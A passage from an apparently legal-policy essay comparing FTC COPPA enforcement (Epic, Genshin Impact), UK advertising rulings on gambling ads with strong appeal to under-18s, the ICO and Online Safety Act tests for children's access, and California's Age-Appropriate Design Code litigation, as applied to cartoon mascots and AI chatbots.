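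Epic had avoided collecting exact ages, but it surveyed players about their living arrangements and occupations. About 70% lived with parents or guardians, and about 80% of those were students. This suggests a young audience, although a student who lives at home could be 11 or 18.

The government also argued that Epic had actual knowledge that some players were under 13. In March 2018, Microsoft told Epic to stop under-13s with Xbox accounts from playing against people on other consoles. Epic eventually used Microsoft's age data to block them from doing so, but did not notify their parents or ask for their consent. In 2019, Epic searched its customer-support messages for signs that US players might be under 13. It found 36,000 such messages and linked them to 15,300 players.

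The survey helped to show that Fortnite as a whole was directed to children, while the Xbox accounts and support messages identified particular users.

Epic began asking some new US players for their birth dates in September 2019. According to the complaint, this check missed most of the hundreds of millions of existing accounts, as well as new players who used a console without creating a named Epic account.

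In *Epic FTC Settlement and moving beyond long-standing industry practices*, Epic Games announced that it had agreed to pay $275 million over children's privacy and $245 million over purchases and refunds. The company wrote that no developer makes a game intending to end up in that position, and complained that decades-old statutes do not specify how gaming businesses should operate. Fortnite had a teen rating, and PC Gamer quoted Epic's warning to other developers that a teen or mature rating no longer meant the government would treat a game as outside COPPA.

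### The case against Genshin Impact

Genshin Impact, a fantasy game released in September 2020, is a closer match for an AI product with a mascot. A small, childlike fairy called Paimon guides players through the game. Paimon's face is also the game's icon in app stores and on social media. Cognosphere, which trades as HoYoverse, publishes the game.

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) prominently cites the game's characters, including Paimon and several heroes who look like young children. It also cites the anime-style graphics and bloodless combat. One advertisement presented three of these heroes as a "Cute Force", decorated with a heart, a pawprint and a clover.

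Children don't necessarily prefer a character that looks like a child. Adults also watch anime and collect cute figures, and the complaint cited no test or survey of whether children liked Paimon more than adults did. The government asked readers to infer the attraction from how Paimon was drawn, much as Joe Camel's critics had done with him.

Its evidence of intent came mainly from marketing. HoYoverse paid influencers to promote the game, including winners and finalists at the Nickelodeon Kids' Choice Awards. In its planning documents, HoYoverse noted whether these influencers were known for videos about Minecraft or Roblox, two games popular with children. Its intermediaries asked talent agencies for people who streamed Minecraft. The company also encouraged some of the influencers to play hide-and-seek in Genshin Impact.

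Minecraft has adult fans, so a request for a Minecraft streamer is not an explicit request for an audience of children. But HoYoverse chose which streamers to pay and could find out who watched them. A California court had drawn a similar inference about R.J. Reynolds from the magazines in which it bought advertisements.

The Genshin Impact case had less evidence about the game's audience than the Fortnite case. The complaint referred to a "substantial number of children" among the players, but the paragraphs arguing that the game was directed to children gave no number or percentage.

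To show actual knowledge, the government alleged that some users of HoYoverse's social network had said they were under 13 or posted pictures or recordings that made it obvious. HoYoverse sometimes removed the post and stopped the user from posting again, but kept using personal information from the child's game account without asking a parent.

HoYoverse told children in its terms not to use the game, but it did not ask for a birth date. In December 2022, after learning of the FTC's investigation, it added a notice to its privacy policy that its services were "not marketed to, or intended for, children". The government treated this as a disclaimer and gave more weight to the company's artwork, paid promotion and plans.

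Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations about both children's privacy and loot boxes, which are packs of random prizes that players can buy. The FTC said the proposed order would bar the company from selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent and require it to delete data it had collected from under-13s unless a parent agreed to let it keep the data.

Cognosphere disputed many of the allegations. In a statement printed in Android Authority's *Genshin Impact maker fined $20M over loot box deception* (2025), the company said that people of various ages enjoy animation-style games and that it had designed Genshin Impact for older teenagers and adults. The game's ratings partly supported this account. The US industry's ratings board rated it T for Teen, but Apple's App Store listed it for ages 12 and up, according to k-ID, a company that sells age-checking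 services. COPPA defines children as those under 13, so the App Store's age range included some children the law covers.

All five commissioners voted to send the case to the Department of Justice. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the COPPA count in full but dissented from three of the other four counts. He did not discuss how much weight Paimon or the anime style should have. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Slaughter (2025) focused on loot boxes and did not discuss the test for whether a service is directed to children.

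### No court ruled on the test

No court decided in either case whether the game was directed to children. The Epic case ended with the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, and the Cognosphere settlement took the same form. "Stipulated" means that both sides agreed to the terms. The judge's signature makes such an order binding on the company without a trial on the allegations.

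The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, or is about to, before it authorises a complaint. At a trial, Epic could have argued that its cartoon graphics were for everyone, and Cognosphere could have demanded figures for its child players. Either company might have won with its argument. Companies may also settle for reasons unrelated to the strength of the case, such as legal costs or bad publicity.

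The complaints are still good evidence of how the FTC reads its own rule. In both, the government combined evidence about design with evidence of marketing, some evidence of child users, and evidence that the company knew particular users were children. It did not ask a court to find that a cartoon character alone was enough for the rule to apply. The Genshin Impact complaint came closer to that because its audience evidence was so general, but it also cited payments to children's favourite video makers.

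### A sales pitch and an AI art site

A company's own statements are sometimes more useful than any drawing as evidence that its service is aimed at children. In 2019, the FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had told the toy company Mattel that it led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11. Google and YouTube settled the case for $170 million.

YouTube is a general platform, so the case depended on its knowledge that particular channels were directed to children. According to the FTC staff guide, a platform must comply with COPPA if it has that knowledge and collects personal information from the channel's viewers. A company that sells advertising by citing its six-year-old viewers, even if it exaggerates, will have trouble telling a regulator that it didn't know about them. The 2025 amendments expressly list representations to third parties as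 evidence.

A company's description of its audience also made a generative AI case easy to decide. In 2024, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry self-regulator, investigated Kidgeni, a website that turned users' written descriptions into pictures and stories. The site called itself "the best place for kids to turn inspirations into art, stories, and more", according to BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Finds KidGeni in Violation of COPPA* (2024). Marcus and Johnson reported in *Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) Finds Kid-directed Generative AI Site* that the unit found the site was directed to children under 13 and had breached both COPPA and the unit's own privacy guidelines.

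Under the COPPA factors, the slogan is a representation to consumers about the intended audience, and making pictures and stories is at least a plausible activity for children. It made no difference that an AI model produced the pictures. The decision does not bind the FTC or a court because it came from a self-regulator that recommends changes.

The same unit later examined Buddy AI, a tutor for children under 12 that speaks through a character called Buddy the Robot. The company came into compliance after the inquiry, according to BBB National Programs' *Following Children's Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025). Buddy is an AI persona, but its audience was clear without studying the robot's face or voice. The audience would be harder to determine for a similar robot whose maker says it is for adults.

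### What COPPA protects

COPPA is well suited to one risk of talking characters, that children may tell them a great deal. The eCFR definition of personal information includes recordings of a child's voice, voiceprints, and facts about a child or parent that a company links to an identifier such as a name or account number. If a nine-year-old tells a friendly robot that she is being bullied at school, and the company stores this with her account, COPPA can require the company to get her parent's consent. The company also cannot keep the information longer than it reasonably needs to.

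COPPA does not set rules for how the robot should answer her. According to the staff guide, Congress did not design the law to protect children from particular types of content.

The FTC has been cautious about restricting even features that bring children back to a service. In 2024, it proposed stopping companies from using certain identifiers, collected without parental consent, to encourage or prompt use of a service. Opponents said this could block homework reminders as well as manipulative notifications. The FTC dropped the proposal as too broad, but said it might still act against harmful practices of this kind under its general power to stop unfair or deceptive conduct.

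In its worst allegations against Epic, the Department of Justice alleged that Fortnite's default settings were an unfair practice under the FTC Act, separately from the COPPA violations. The game switched on voice and text chat by default and matched children with strangers, some of whom bullied or sexually harassed them. One parent told Epic that a nine-year-old boy had been shaken when an online friend said he was going to kill himself that night. Shortly after the launch, Epic's director of user experience asked the company's leaders to avoid voice chat or at least let players choose to turn it on.

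Unlike a COPPA case, an unfairness case requires evidence of actual or likely injury. The commissioners had split over such evidence in the Joe Camel case, and Ferguson raised a similar objection about Genshin Impact. He accepted that selling certain addictive activities to children might be unfair, but wrote that the FTC had not assembled the strong evidence it would need.

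## British gambling advertisements and the test of strong appeal

In Britain, a gambling company has to satisfy the advertising regulator that its advertisement is unlikely to appeal strongly to under-18s. The regulator doesn't need to show that the advertisement led any child to place a bet, so it avoids the argument about injury that divided the FTC over Joe Camel.

British law already bars under-18s from licensed gambling, so the advertising rule governs how gambling is promoted, not who can gamble. If the regulator bans a cartoon elephant from a Facebook advertisement, adults can still play the slot game that features the elephant, and the casino must still check players' ages.

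### Who writes and enforces the rule

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for advertisements outside television and radio, and a sister committee writes the code for broadcasting. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent regulator, enforces both. It investigates complaints and looks for advertisements that break the codes itself, partly with an AI system that searches the web.

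When the ASA rules against an advertisement, it tells the company not to run the ad again in that form. CAP's *Enforcement Notice Gambling ads with strong appeal to under 18s*, which applied from June 11, 2026, warned that CAP might refer non-compliant companies to the social media platform or to the Gambling Commission, which licenses betting firms. Following the guidance is a condition of those licences, according to the law firm Wiggin.

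The ASA does not decide whether gambling companies should be able to advertise at all. In *Keeping gambling advertising responsible and protecting young people*, it called that a matter for the government and Parliament.

### From particular appeal to strong appeal

Until October 2022, the code prohibited gambling advertisements of "particular appeal" to under-18s, meaning those that appealed more to them than to adults. Since then, it has prohibited advertisements of "strong appeal" to under-18s, regardless of how much they appeal to adults.

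Suppose a betting app's mascot is a cartoon badger, and a survey finds that 60% of under-18s and 60% of adults like it. The badger passes the old test of particular appeal because it is no more popular with children than with adults. It may fail the new test of strong appeal because most children like it. If only 4% of each group liked it, it would probably pass both tests. If 60% of children and 95% of adults liked it, it would pass the old test more easily, but its result under the new test would not change.

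The new test has no fixed percentage at which appeal becomes strong. CAP's *Gambling and lotteries advertising* (2022) explains that the test covers material where there is "a reasonable case" that it might unduly attract under-18s' attention. The ASA considers under-18s as a whole and narrower groups, such as young children or teenagers, so it could rule against Bramble even if only the youngest children liked him.

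The ASA had ruled that drawings in the Japanese comic style of manga did not have particular appeal to children, but CAP warned that they probably would have strong appeal under the new test because so many teenagers follow the style. The new test also covers more advertisements with sports stars. These were hard to restrict when the test compared appeal to children with appeal to adults, because sports stars have many adult fans.

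CAP began consulting on the change in October 2020, after the charity GambleAware published a report on how gambling marketing affects children, young people and vulnerable adults, according to Solicitors Journal's *CAP announces changes to law on gambling ads* (2022). ASA's *Time for gambling advertising to shape up* put the average number of gambling advertisements children saw on television at 2.2 a week, the lowest in twelve years. CAP was mainly concerned with the content of those advertisements, which might influence children's attitudes to gambling later in life even if they could not bet yet.

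### What CAP tells advertisers to avoid

CAP's 2022 guidance covers most of what makes up character design, including voice and manner:

- **Animals and toys.** Advertisers should avoid "cuddly" or "cute" animals and, in particular, characters that resemble soft toys.
- **Colours and features.** Colourful characters and those with exaggerated features are more likely to have strong appeal. Advertisers should typically avoid enlarged eyes.
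- **Familiar types.** Pirates, princesses, superheroes, robots and fairy-tale characters are risky. Santa Claus, the Tooth Fairy and the Easter Bunny are likely to have strong appeal however an artist draws them.
- **Names.** Under the old test, the ASA had ruled against names such as "Piggy Payout" and "Fluffy Favourites" when they appeared with childlike pictures. An advertiser may still refer to such a game in general terms.
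- **Speech.** No character should sound like a child. Advertisers should avoid youth slang and text abbreviations, even if adults use them too, as well as slapstick and juvenile humour.

More lifelike or obviously adult characters are more likely to be acceptable. There is some allowance for a company's logo, but it does not cover brand mascots. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, let companies keep cartoons that were already in their corporate logos.

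CAP updated the guidance in October 2025, mainly the parts on sport, social media and context. In 2026 the ASA was still applying the advice on cartoons and robots.

### An elephant, a shark, some sweets and a fisherman

The online casino Mr Vegas ran a Facebook advertisement in February 2026 with small pictures, known as tiles, promoting its slot games. The ASA (2026) examined four of the tiles separately.

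| Game | Picture | Mr Vegas's defence | The ASA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink Elephants 2 | Large pink cartoon elephant | Surreal, with frightening eyes and armour-like features | Strong appeal: cute, like a storybook animal, and similar to the *Ice Age* films |
| Razor Returns | Robot shark with large teeth | An aggressive metal predator, in a style common in adult games | Strong appeal: a robot with exaggerated features in a bright seascape |
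| Sweet Bonanza | Bubbly, multicoloured lettering | No character, and adults also like sweet-themed images | Acceptable: no prominent childlike feature, and any sweets were obscured |
| Big Bass Bonanza | Bearded fisherman holding a fish | Clearly an adult, doing something adults enjoy | Acceptable: muted clothes and a fairly lifelike fish |

Mr Vegas also argued that the artwork was inseparable from games that licensed developers had made for adults. The ASA accepted that the games were for adults but said the company still had to choose its pictures carefully, so the developers' intent was no defence. The elephant and the shark were enough to put the whole advertisement in breach.

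The headline of SBC News' *Gambling mascot proves too cute for UK adverts watchdog* (2026) fits the elephant but not the shark, which the ASA agreed was unlikely to seem cute. The shark failed largely because it was a robot, and robots were on CAP's list. The Sweet Bonanza lettering passed despite its bright colours, so bright colours alone were not enough to fail an advert.

The ASA compared the tiles with CAP's list and with children's films and books, but cited no survey or experiment on how children reacted to any of them. The comparison is a reasonable way to spot a resemblance, but weak evidence of how strongly children liked a particular shark. The decision on the fisherman was also close, since the ASA conceded that such a character could appear in a children's cartoon.

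### Gary Neville's followers and Thierry Henry's

For celebrities, the ASA can use audience figures. In February 2023, Sky Bet promoted a tweet with a video of Gary Neville, a former Manchester United and England footballer, discussing who would win the Premier League. The ASA ruled against the ad that October. After an independent review, it published a revised ruling in October 2025 with the same result.

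Sky Bet argued that Neville had retired in 2011, when the oldest of today's children were very small, and that people now knew him as a television pundit, businessman and political commentator. Only 1.2% of the audience for his football series *The Overlap* was aged 13 to 17. The company had also targeted the tweet at users registered as over 25.

The ASA accepted much of this. It agreed that discussion of tactics interests young people less than playing does, and that Neville's television work alone would have made him only a moderate risk. His social media following changed the result:

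- 5% of his 1.6 million Instagram followers had registered as under 18, which came to 80,000 accounts.
- 1% of his 5.5 million followers on X (then Twitter) had done so, which came to about 55,000.

The ASA considered the total of 135,000 significant in absolute terms. It reasoned that following someone is an active choice that shows interest, and that the true total could be higher because it had no figures for TikTok or Facebook. Some children probably followed Neville on both Instagram and X, but the ASA said advertisers should assume that the accounts belonged to different people unless they had data showing otherwise.

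Neville would almost certainly have passed the old test, since adults made up at least 95% of his followers on both platforms. Under the new test, even a small percentage of under-18s can be decisive if the following is very large. The FTC had seen a similar problem when it declined to exempt services with a low percentage of child users.

The Neville case left advertisers unsure what counted as strong appeal. The law firm Osborne Clarke contrasted Neville's 135,000 young followers with the 7,500 of Stuart Broad, a retired cricketer whom the ASA had cleared. In its updated guidance, CAP (2025) adopted a rule of thumb that 100,000 or more followers registered as under 18, across all platforms, indicate strong appeal. The ASA may still decide either way based on other evidence.

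In May 2026, the ASA rejected a University of Bristol researcher's complaint about an Instagram post in which the betting company Betway used Thierry Henry, a former Arsenal and France striker. Henry had 177,120 under-18 followers, more than Neville's total, but Betway pointed out that only 11% of Henry's followers of all ages were in Britain. It applied that percentage to the under-18s and estimated that 19,483 of them were in Britain.

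The ASA accepted the estimate as reasonable. It acknowledged that some children would have given a false age, but thought the error would have to be very large to bring the number near 100,000. It also considered viral clips of Henry on television, some with millions of views, but decided that many of the viewers were probably abroad and that the clips included match analysis as well as jokes.

The ASA thought Neville appealed too much to the young but Henry did not, yet it counted their followers differently. It used an estimate of British followers for Henry, while Neville's 135,000 was not limited to Britain. If fewer than about three-quarters of those accounts were British, he too would have been below 100,000.

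Neville spent his playing career in England and appears regularly on British television, so a larger share of his young followers may well live there. The ASA also lacked some of his figures. Both results could therefore be right, but the ASA should have made the same calculation for both men.

### The reversal over Ladbucks

The ASA can also change its mind about an advertisement. In December 2024, the bookmaker Ladbrokes advertised "Ladbucks", free tokens that customers could collect and exchange for rewards such as free bets. Two people complained that the name would appeal strongly to under-18s.

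The ASA upheld the complaints in June 2025. According to MediaWrites' *ASA reverses Ladbrokes Ladbucks ruling on appeal* (2026), the regulator found that the name, the coin and references to a store and arcade would remind under-18s of V-Bucks and Robux, the currencies of Fortnite and the games platform Roblox. It reversed the decision in April 2026 after Ladbrokes appealed.

Ladbrokes argued that "bucks" was ordinary slang for money and that the tokens' name was a play on the company's own name. Its tokens were free, while players had to buy V-Bucks and Robux. It also pointed out that the advertisements had no cartoon characters, fantasy scenes or jokes.

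The decision depended on whether the resemblance was general or specific. CAP lets companies advertise gambling products that resemble video games, as long as the pictures do not "invite obvious comparisons" with games popular among under-18s. The ASA noted that a Ladbuck and a V-Buck were both round and shiny with initials in the middle. But the Ladbuck was dark red and translucent, the V-Buck was bright blue, and poker chips had long been part of adult gambling. This time, the ASA concluded that the similarities were not obvious enough.

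The revised reasoning is more careful, because almost any token resembles some coin in a game. But a company that read the June 2025 ruling would have had good reason to drop a similar design that the ASA now considers acceptable.

### AI-generated people

The rules still apply when an advertiser uses AI to depict a person. In May 2025, the betting company Midnite posted an AI-generated video of the England footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold giving a farewell speech. Midnite labelled it a parody and argued that it was topical humour, not advertising. The ASA ruled against the video because viewers would clearly recognise him.

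Under a separate rule, nobody who is or seems to be under 25 may gamble or play a significant role in most gambling advertisements. Evans (2026), in *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad*, reported that the ASA applied this rule to an AI-generated man because of his youthful face, casual style and excited manner. The marketing company that made the advertisement had argued that he was not real and so had no age, according to Tupikova (2026) in *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*, but the ASA judged him by the age he appeared to be.

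### Advertising only to verified adults

The strong-appeal rule does not apply where a company can, for all practical purposes, exclude everyone under 18. A casino may show the pink elephant to customers who have logged in after a strict age check, or email it to people whose ages it has confirmed through payment data or credit checks. The ban on tobacco cartoons had no exception for adults-only places. If the gambling rule covered AI assistants, a company could show a toy-like mascot to users who had passed a strict age check, but not on a billboard.

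A user's own statement of age is not enough to meet the standard. Mr Vegas had set its Facebook advertisement to reach only adults and built its target lists from verified customers. In response, the ASA cited a 2025 survey for Ofcom, the communications regulator, which suggested that one in five children aged 8 to 17 with their own online profile were registered as adults. The ASA also decided in the Ladbucks case that showing an advertisement on television after 9 p.m. did not meet the standard.

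Advertisements by Play'n GO, which makes casino games, show why the standard is strict. In April 2025, its online banners appeared beside children's email inboxes, with pictures of three large-eyed anime princesses and the Easter Bunny dressed as a superhero. Another banner showed a robot DJ and appeared beside an inbox whose owner's age the ASA did not give. The company accepted that the pictures could appeal to children, but argued that the games needed an "adult mindset" and so could not attract children.

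Play'n GO had asked visitors to its website to confirm they were old enough to gamble, then used their browsing data to show them advertisements elsewhere. It admitted that a child using the same device might see them. The ASA ruled against all three banners. It considered whether the pictures would appeal to children, not whether children would understand or enjoy the games.

### How predictable the rulings are

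Some cases are easy to predict. An advertiser who read CAP's list would have known that an Easter Bunny and a robot were risky, and CAP's 2026 notice groups earlier rulings on sports stars by type. CAP also advises companies on specific advertisements before publication, whereas the FTC will not say whether a particular service is directed to children. However, CAP's guidance does not bind the ASA when it considers a complaint.

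Other cases depend much more on judgement, and CAP concedes that assessing appeal is "to an extent, subjective". In *Same rule, different outcome*, the law firm CMS questioned where the line lay after the ASA ruled against Play'n GO but cleared emojis in a Mecca Bingo post. SBC News described gambling advertising as increasingly confusing for bookmakers in its article *Gary Neville, Lewis Hamilton & Chelsea shine light on confusing business* (2025). Wiggin thought even the updated guidance might leave companies with the same questions.

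The follower count is the most precise part of the test, but it relies on ages that users enter themselves. The ASA does not trust those ages when a company uses them to keep children away from an advertisement. The count probably understates appeal to children, since a 14-year-old who registered as 20 counts as an adult.

A newly invented character usually has no followers. CAP tells advertisers that the ASA will judge such a character by its appearance and behaviour, and is likely to uphold a complaint if the advertiser's evidence is insufficient. An advertiser in doubt could test the character with children before using it, but drawing a different one is often cheaper.

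## Services likely to be accessed by children: the British test and California's version

When the ASA ruled against Mr Vegas's pink elephant, it considered how strongly the picture would appeal to under-18s. Two other British regulators ask whether children are likely to use a service. Cartoons can be evidence of that, as can user counts or repeated complaints from parents.

California adapted the British test in 2022 in a law that explicitly mentions cartoons. A technology trade association has been challenging that law in court ever since, and its arguments raise the question of whether an American state may burden a company for using cartoons.

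### Why ask who will use a service

A law that covers only products companies aim at children would miss much of children's chatbot use, because the best-known chatbots are general assistants. Eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

California's legislators were also unhappy with the actual-knowledge test. A committee report criticized existing laws for letting platforms treat everyone as an adult until they actually knew that a user was a child. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cites the report in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), its opinion on the California law. A company gains much less from not knowing its users' ages if its duties depend on whether children are likely to use its service.

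The drawback is breadth, since a company can owe duties because of users it has told to stay away.

### The Information Commissioner's test

The Children's Code is a set of data protection standards for online services that children are likely to use. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote the code and applies it. In September 2022, the ICO clarified that the code covers adult-only services if children are likely to use them. According to the ICO's *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children*, a ban on under-18s in the terms of service does not exempt a service that children use anyway.

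A service not aimed at children comes under the code if a "significant number" of them use it or are likely to. By "significant", the ICO means more than trivial. It has refused to set a figure because the answer depends partly on what the service does with personal data. A few hundred children might be significant for an app that profiles its users and shares the results, but not for one that collects almost nothing. This lets the ICO concentrate on riskier services, though it makes the threshold harder for companies to predict.

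The ICO's list of evidence includes child users as a share of all users or of all British children, complaints from parents, clicks on child-focused advertisements, and whether children like similar services. It also includes design features such as cartoons, animation and music, and any toys that go with the service. The ICO illustrates the test with invented companies, and warns that their figures are not benchmarks:

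| Invented service | Evidence about children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dating site popular with young adults | More than 50,000 of about 2 million monthly users are 15 to 17 | Covered |
| Dating site for over-50s | Probably fewer than 20 of about 200,000 monthly users | Not covered |
| Video game for over-18s | Cartoon animations, popular clips of teenagers playing, many complaints from parents | Covered |
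| Social media service for over-18s | Cartoon videos and bright colours; software flags 1% to 3% of logged-in users as under age | Covered |

The ICO treats cartoons as a sign that children are likely to access the last two companies' services, but in both cases it also cites evidence that children used them. None of its examples brings a service under the code because of a cartoon alone. A new product has no evidence of child users yet, so its appearance may matter more. The code tells companies to comply if the "nature, content or presentation" of a service makes them think children will want to use it.

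If an adults-only service meets the test, its company can either apply the code's standards to all users, in proportion to the risk, or avoid the code by using reliable age checks to keep children out. Under COPPA, a mixed-audience service may not simply block the children it identifies. The maker of an adult assistant with a toy-like mascot could therefore find it easier to avoid these duties in Britain than in the United States.

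Some companies need not change anything. The ICO describes a sewing site that children may use for school. The site already has strong privacy settings, so the company just records its reasoning.

Like COPPA, the code covers data, not how an AI character responds to a child. A newer British duty has the same trigger and also concerns data. Mondaq reports that companies must consider, among other things, that children have different needs at different ages.

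### The Online Safety Act: whether children can get in

The *Online Safety Act 2023* uses almost the same trigger for heavier duties. A service that children are likely to use must assess the risks it poses to them and take measures to protect them. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Every service covered by this part of the Act must carry out a children's access assessment. The first stage is to decide whether children can access the service. Ofcom's *Children's access assessments Guidance* allows a company to answer no only if it has "highly effective" age assurance and controls that block anyone the checks have not identified as an adult.

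The company has to show that its method of checking age is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Matching a face to photo ID or estimating age from a face might qualify, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024, updated June 2026). A line in the terms of service does not qualify, nor does a box where users type their age. Payment by debit card is not enough, because children can have debit cards. The company must also deal with workarounds that children could easily find.

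A company that meets this standard can end the assessment there, whatever its product looks like. Even an assistant with a plush mascot and a squeaky voice would not count as likely to be accessed by children if users had to pass a strict age check first. The company must keep its evidence and repeat the assessment within a year, or sooner if it learns that children are getting past the check.

### The Online Safety Act: numbers and attraction

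If children can access the service, the company next considers the Act's "child user condition". A service meets this condition if a significant number of its users are children, or if it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number of children.

The number of children actually using a service can be "significant" in absolute terms or as a share of its British users. Even a relatively small number can qualify, and Ofcom tells companies to err on the side of caution. It also says a company cannot conclude that it has few child users from the ages people entered, from desktop data when most children might be on phones, or from registered accounts when anyone can use the service without one.

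Typed-in ages are still useful as evidence that children use a service, since a user who claims to be 14 probably is a child. The ASA reasoned similarly when it treated the number of Gary Neville's young followers as a minimum.

Because ages are hard to establish, Ofcom suggests that many companies go straight to whether their service is of a kind likely to attract children. It lists four main considerations:

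- whether the service benefits children, for example by teaching or entertaining them
- whether its content appeals to them
- whether its design appeals to them
- whether children are part of the company's commercial strategy

Ofcom's examples of content that appeals to children include cartoons, music, jokes, sport and gaming, but also homework help, careers advice, friendship, mental health, petitions and making money. A wide range of content usually makes a service more likely to meet the condition. A general chatbot can discuss all of these subjects, so it would probably meet the condition even without a mascot. Ofcom adds that children tend to take up new technology early.

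On design, Ofcom mentions bright, bold colours, cartoons, storylines and "characters that capture their imagination". It also counts functions that children like, such as making a profile or sending direct messages. The guidance does not score any of these or compare how much children and adults like them.

Design seems to matter less when the subject is unlikely to interest children. In one of Ofcom's hypothetical examples, a website about sport for older people in London has some features that children like to use, but the company may still conclude from the site's content and marketing that children are unlikely to visit. Ofcom also doubts that a forum about re-mortgaging would interest even teenagers who want to make money. By this reasoning, adding a cartoon duckling to a pensions forum would not necessarily bring the forum within the children's duties.

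The assessment rules encourage companies to accept that children use their services. A company that reaches this conclusion only has to record it, while one that concludes otherwise must keep evidence on both parts of the condition and reassess at least once a year. It must also reassess before any significant design change that could affect the answer, which might include introducing a cartoon host. If a company never does the first assessment, the law treats its service as likely to be accessed by children. Ofcom expects most services without highly effective age checks to fall into that category.

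### Which AI chatbots the Act covers

Parliament wrote these duties for search services and for "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what other users have posted or shared. A chatbot comes under the Act if it is one of these services or part of one, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains. AI-generated pictures and text that users share on a user-to-user service count as user content, just as their own writing would.

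The Act therefore covers a chatbot that searches the live internet, and it can cover one that lets users share content with each other. It does not cover a standalone chatbot that does neither. The providers of two assistants with the same plush mascot and the same child users could have different duties if only one assistant searches the web.

Ofcom reached this limit in early 2026, while investigating the social media platform X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI, which provides the separate Grok app. Ministers conceded in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI.

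The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. On December 8, 2026, the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use this power, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the department responsible for online safety. The proposals also cover image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

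That power would not fully close the gap for children. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* points out that it is limited to illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Much of what worries parents is legal, such as a cartoon companion that tells a lonely twelve-year-old it is her only real friend. Until Parliament goes further, a standalone chatbot can attract many children without being subject to the Act's child-safety duties. The Children's Code would probably still apply to how it handles data, because the code does not depend on whether a service searches the web or lets users share posts.

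### California's six indicators

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act applies to businesses above a certain size whose online services children under 18 are likely to use. The legislature passed it unanimously in 2022. A service meets the definition if it is reasonable to expect children to use it, judging by six indicators:

- (A) It is directed to children as COPPA defines the term.
- (B) Reliable evidence about its audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
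- (C) It carries advertisements marketed to children.
- (D) It is substantially similar to a service that meets indicator B.
- (E) Its design includes features known to interest children, for example cartoons, games, music or celebrities they like.
- (F) The company's own research shows that a significant amount of its audience is children.

The Ninth Circuit read the list to mean that any one of the six indicators is enough to bring a service under the law. The judges pointed out that indicator D would make no sense unless B were enough on its own. NetChoice, the trade association challenging the law, read the indicators the same way.

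This makes the California definition much stricter about cartoons than the British tests. The ICO and Ofcom weigh a cartoon along with the other evidence. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, California could cover the tax software with the duckling under indicator E even if all its users were adults. The definition also requires a reasonable expectation that children will use the service, so the company might argue that nobody could expect this of tax software, but the court's reading leaves little room for that defence.

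A business can owe up to $2,500 in fines per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $25 million.

### *NetChoice v. Bonta*, ruling by ruling

NetChoice, which represents large technology companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, before the law took effect. It has objected both to the coverage definition, which decides who must comply, and to particular duties. The courts have treated these two kinds of objection differently.

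| Ruling | Coverage definition | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| District court, 2023 | NetChoice had not yet made its separate challenge | Blocked the whole law |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2024 | Not at issue | Kept the block on risk assessments and closely connected provisions; sent most of the rest back |
| District court, 2025 | Held that it probably regulated speech by its content, and blocked the whole law again | Also blocked seven provisions individually |
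| Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | Lifted the block, because NetChoice had not proved its case | Lifted the block on age estimation; kept it on the data-use limits and the ban on manipulative design |

All four were preliminary rulings about whether the state could enforce the law while the case continued. None was a final judgment on whether the law is constitutional.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report on and reduce the risks their services posed to children, including exposure to harmful material. The court reasoned that this forced companies to judge and describe content. A safety duty can therefore regulate speech if it requires a company to give an opinion on what is harmful to read.

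NetChoice then challenged the definition itself. It argued that the whole law depends on content, because a company cannot tell whether children are likely to use its service without looking at what it publishes. The district judge, Beth Labson Freeman, agreed. She observed that the law would treat a business differently for offering games, cartoons or music that appealed to children.

In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit disagreed, mainly because NetChoice had challenged the definition in general rather than for particular companies. To win, NetChoice had to show how the definition would apply across all the businesses it covered, and that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. Most of NetChoice's evidence was about companies that publish content, and it had no good answer to California's point that children might also use ride-hailing apps, ticket sellers and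 payment services.

The court also said that indicators B and F depend on the ages of a service's users, which companies often already know, rather than on what the service publishes. It accepted that C and E "may indeed require" a company to review its content. It declined to decide whether any indicator necessarily targets expression.

Two groups of duties failed instead because the judges found them too vague. California had banned uses of a child's data that were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being, and had applied a similar standard to dark patterns, designs that manipulate users' choices. The state offered clear examples, such as connecting a child with an abuser, but the court asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users could not know in advance which of these would count, or whether one upset child would be enough.

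The court let the age-estimation requirement stand for now. A company must estimate which users are children, with a degree of certainty suited to the risk, or give all users the privacy protections meant for children. The court noted that this duty does not, on its face, restrict content, and that a company can avoid estimating ages by choosing the second option.

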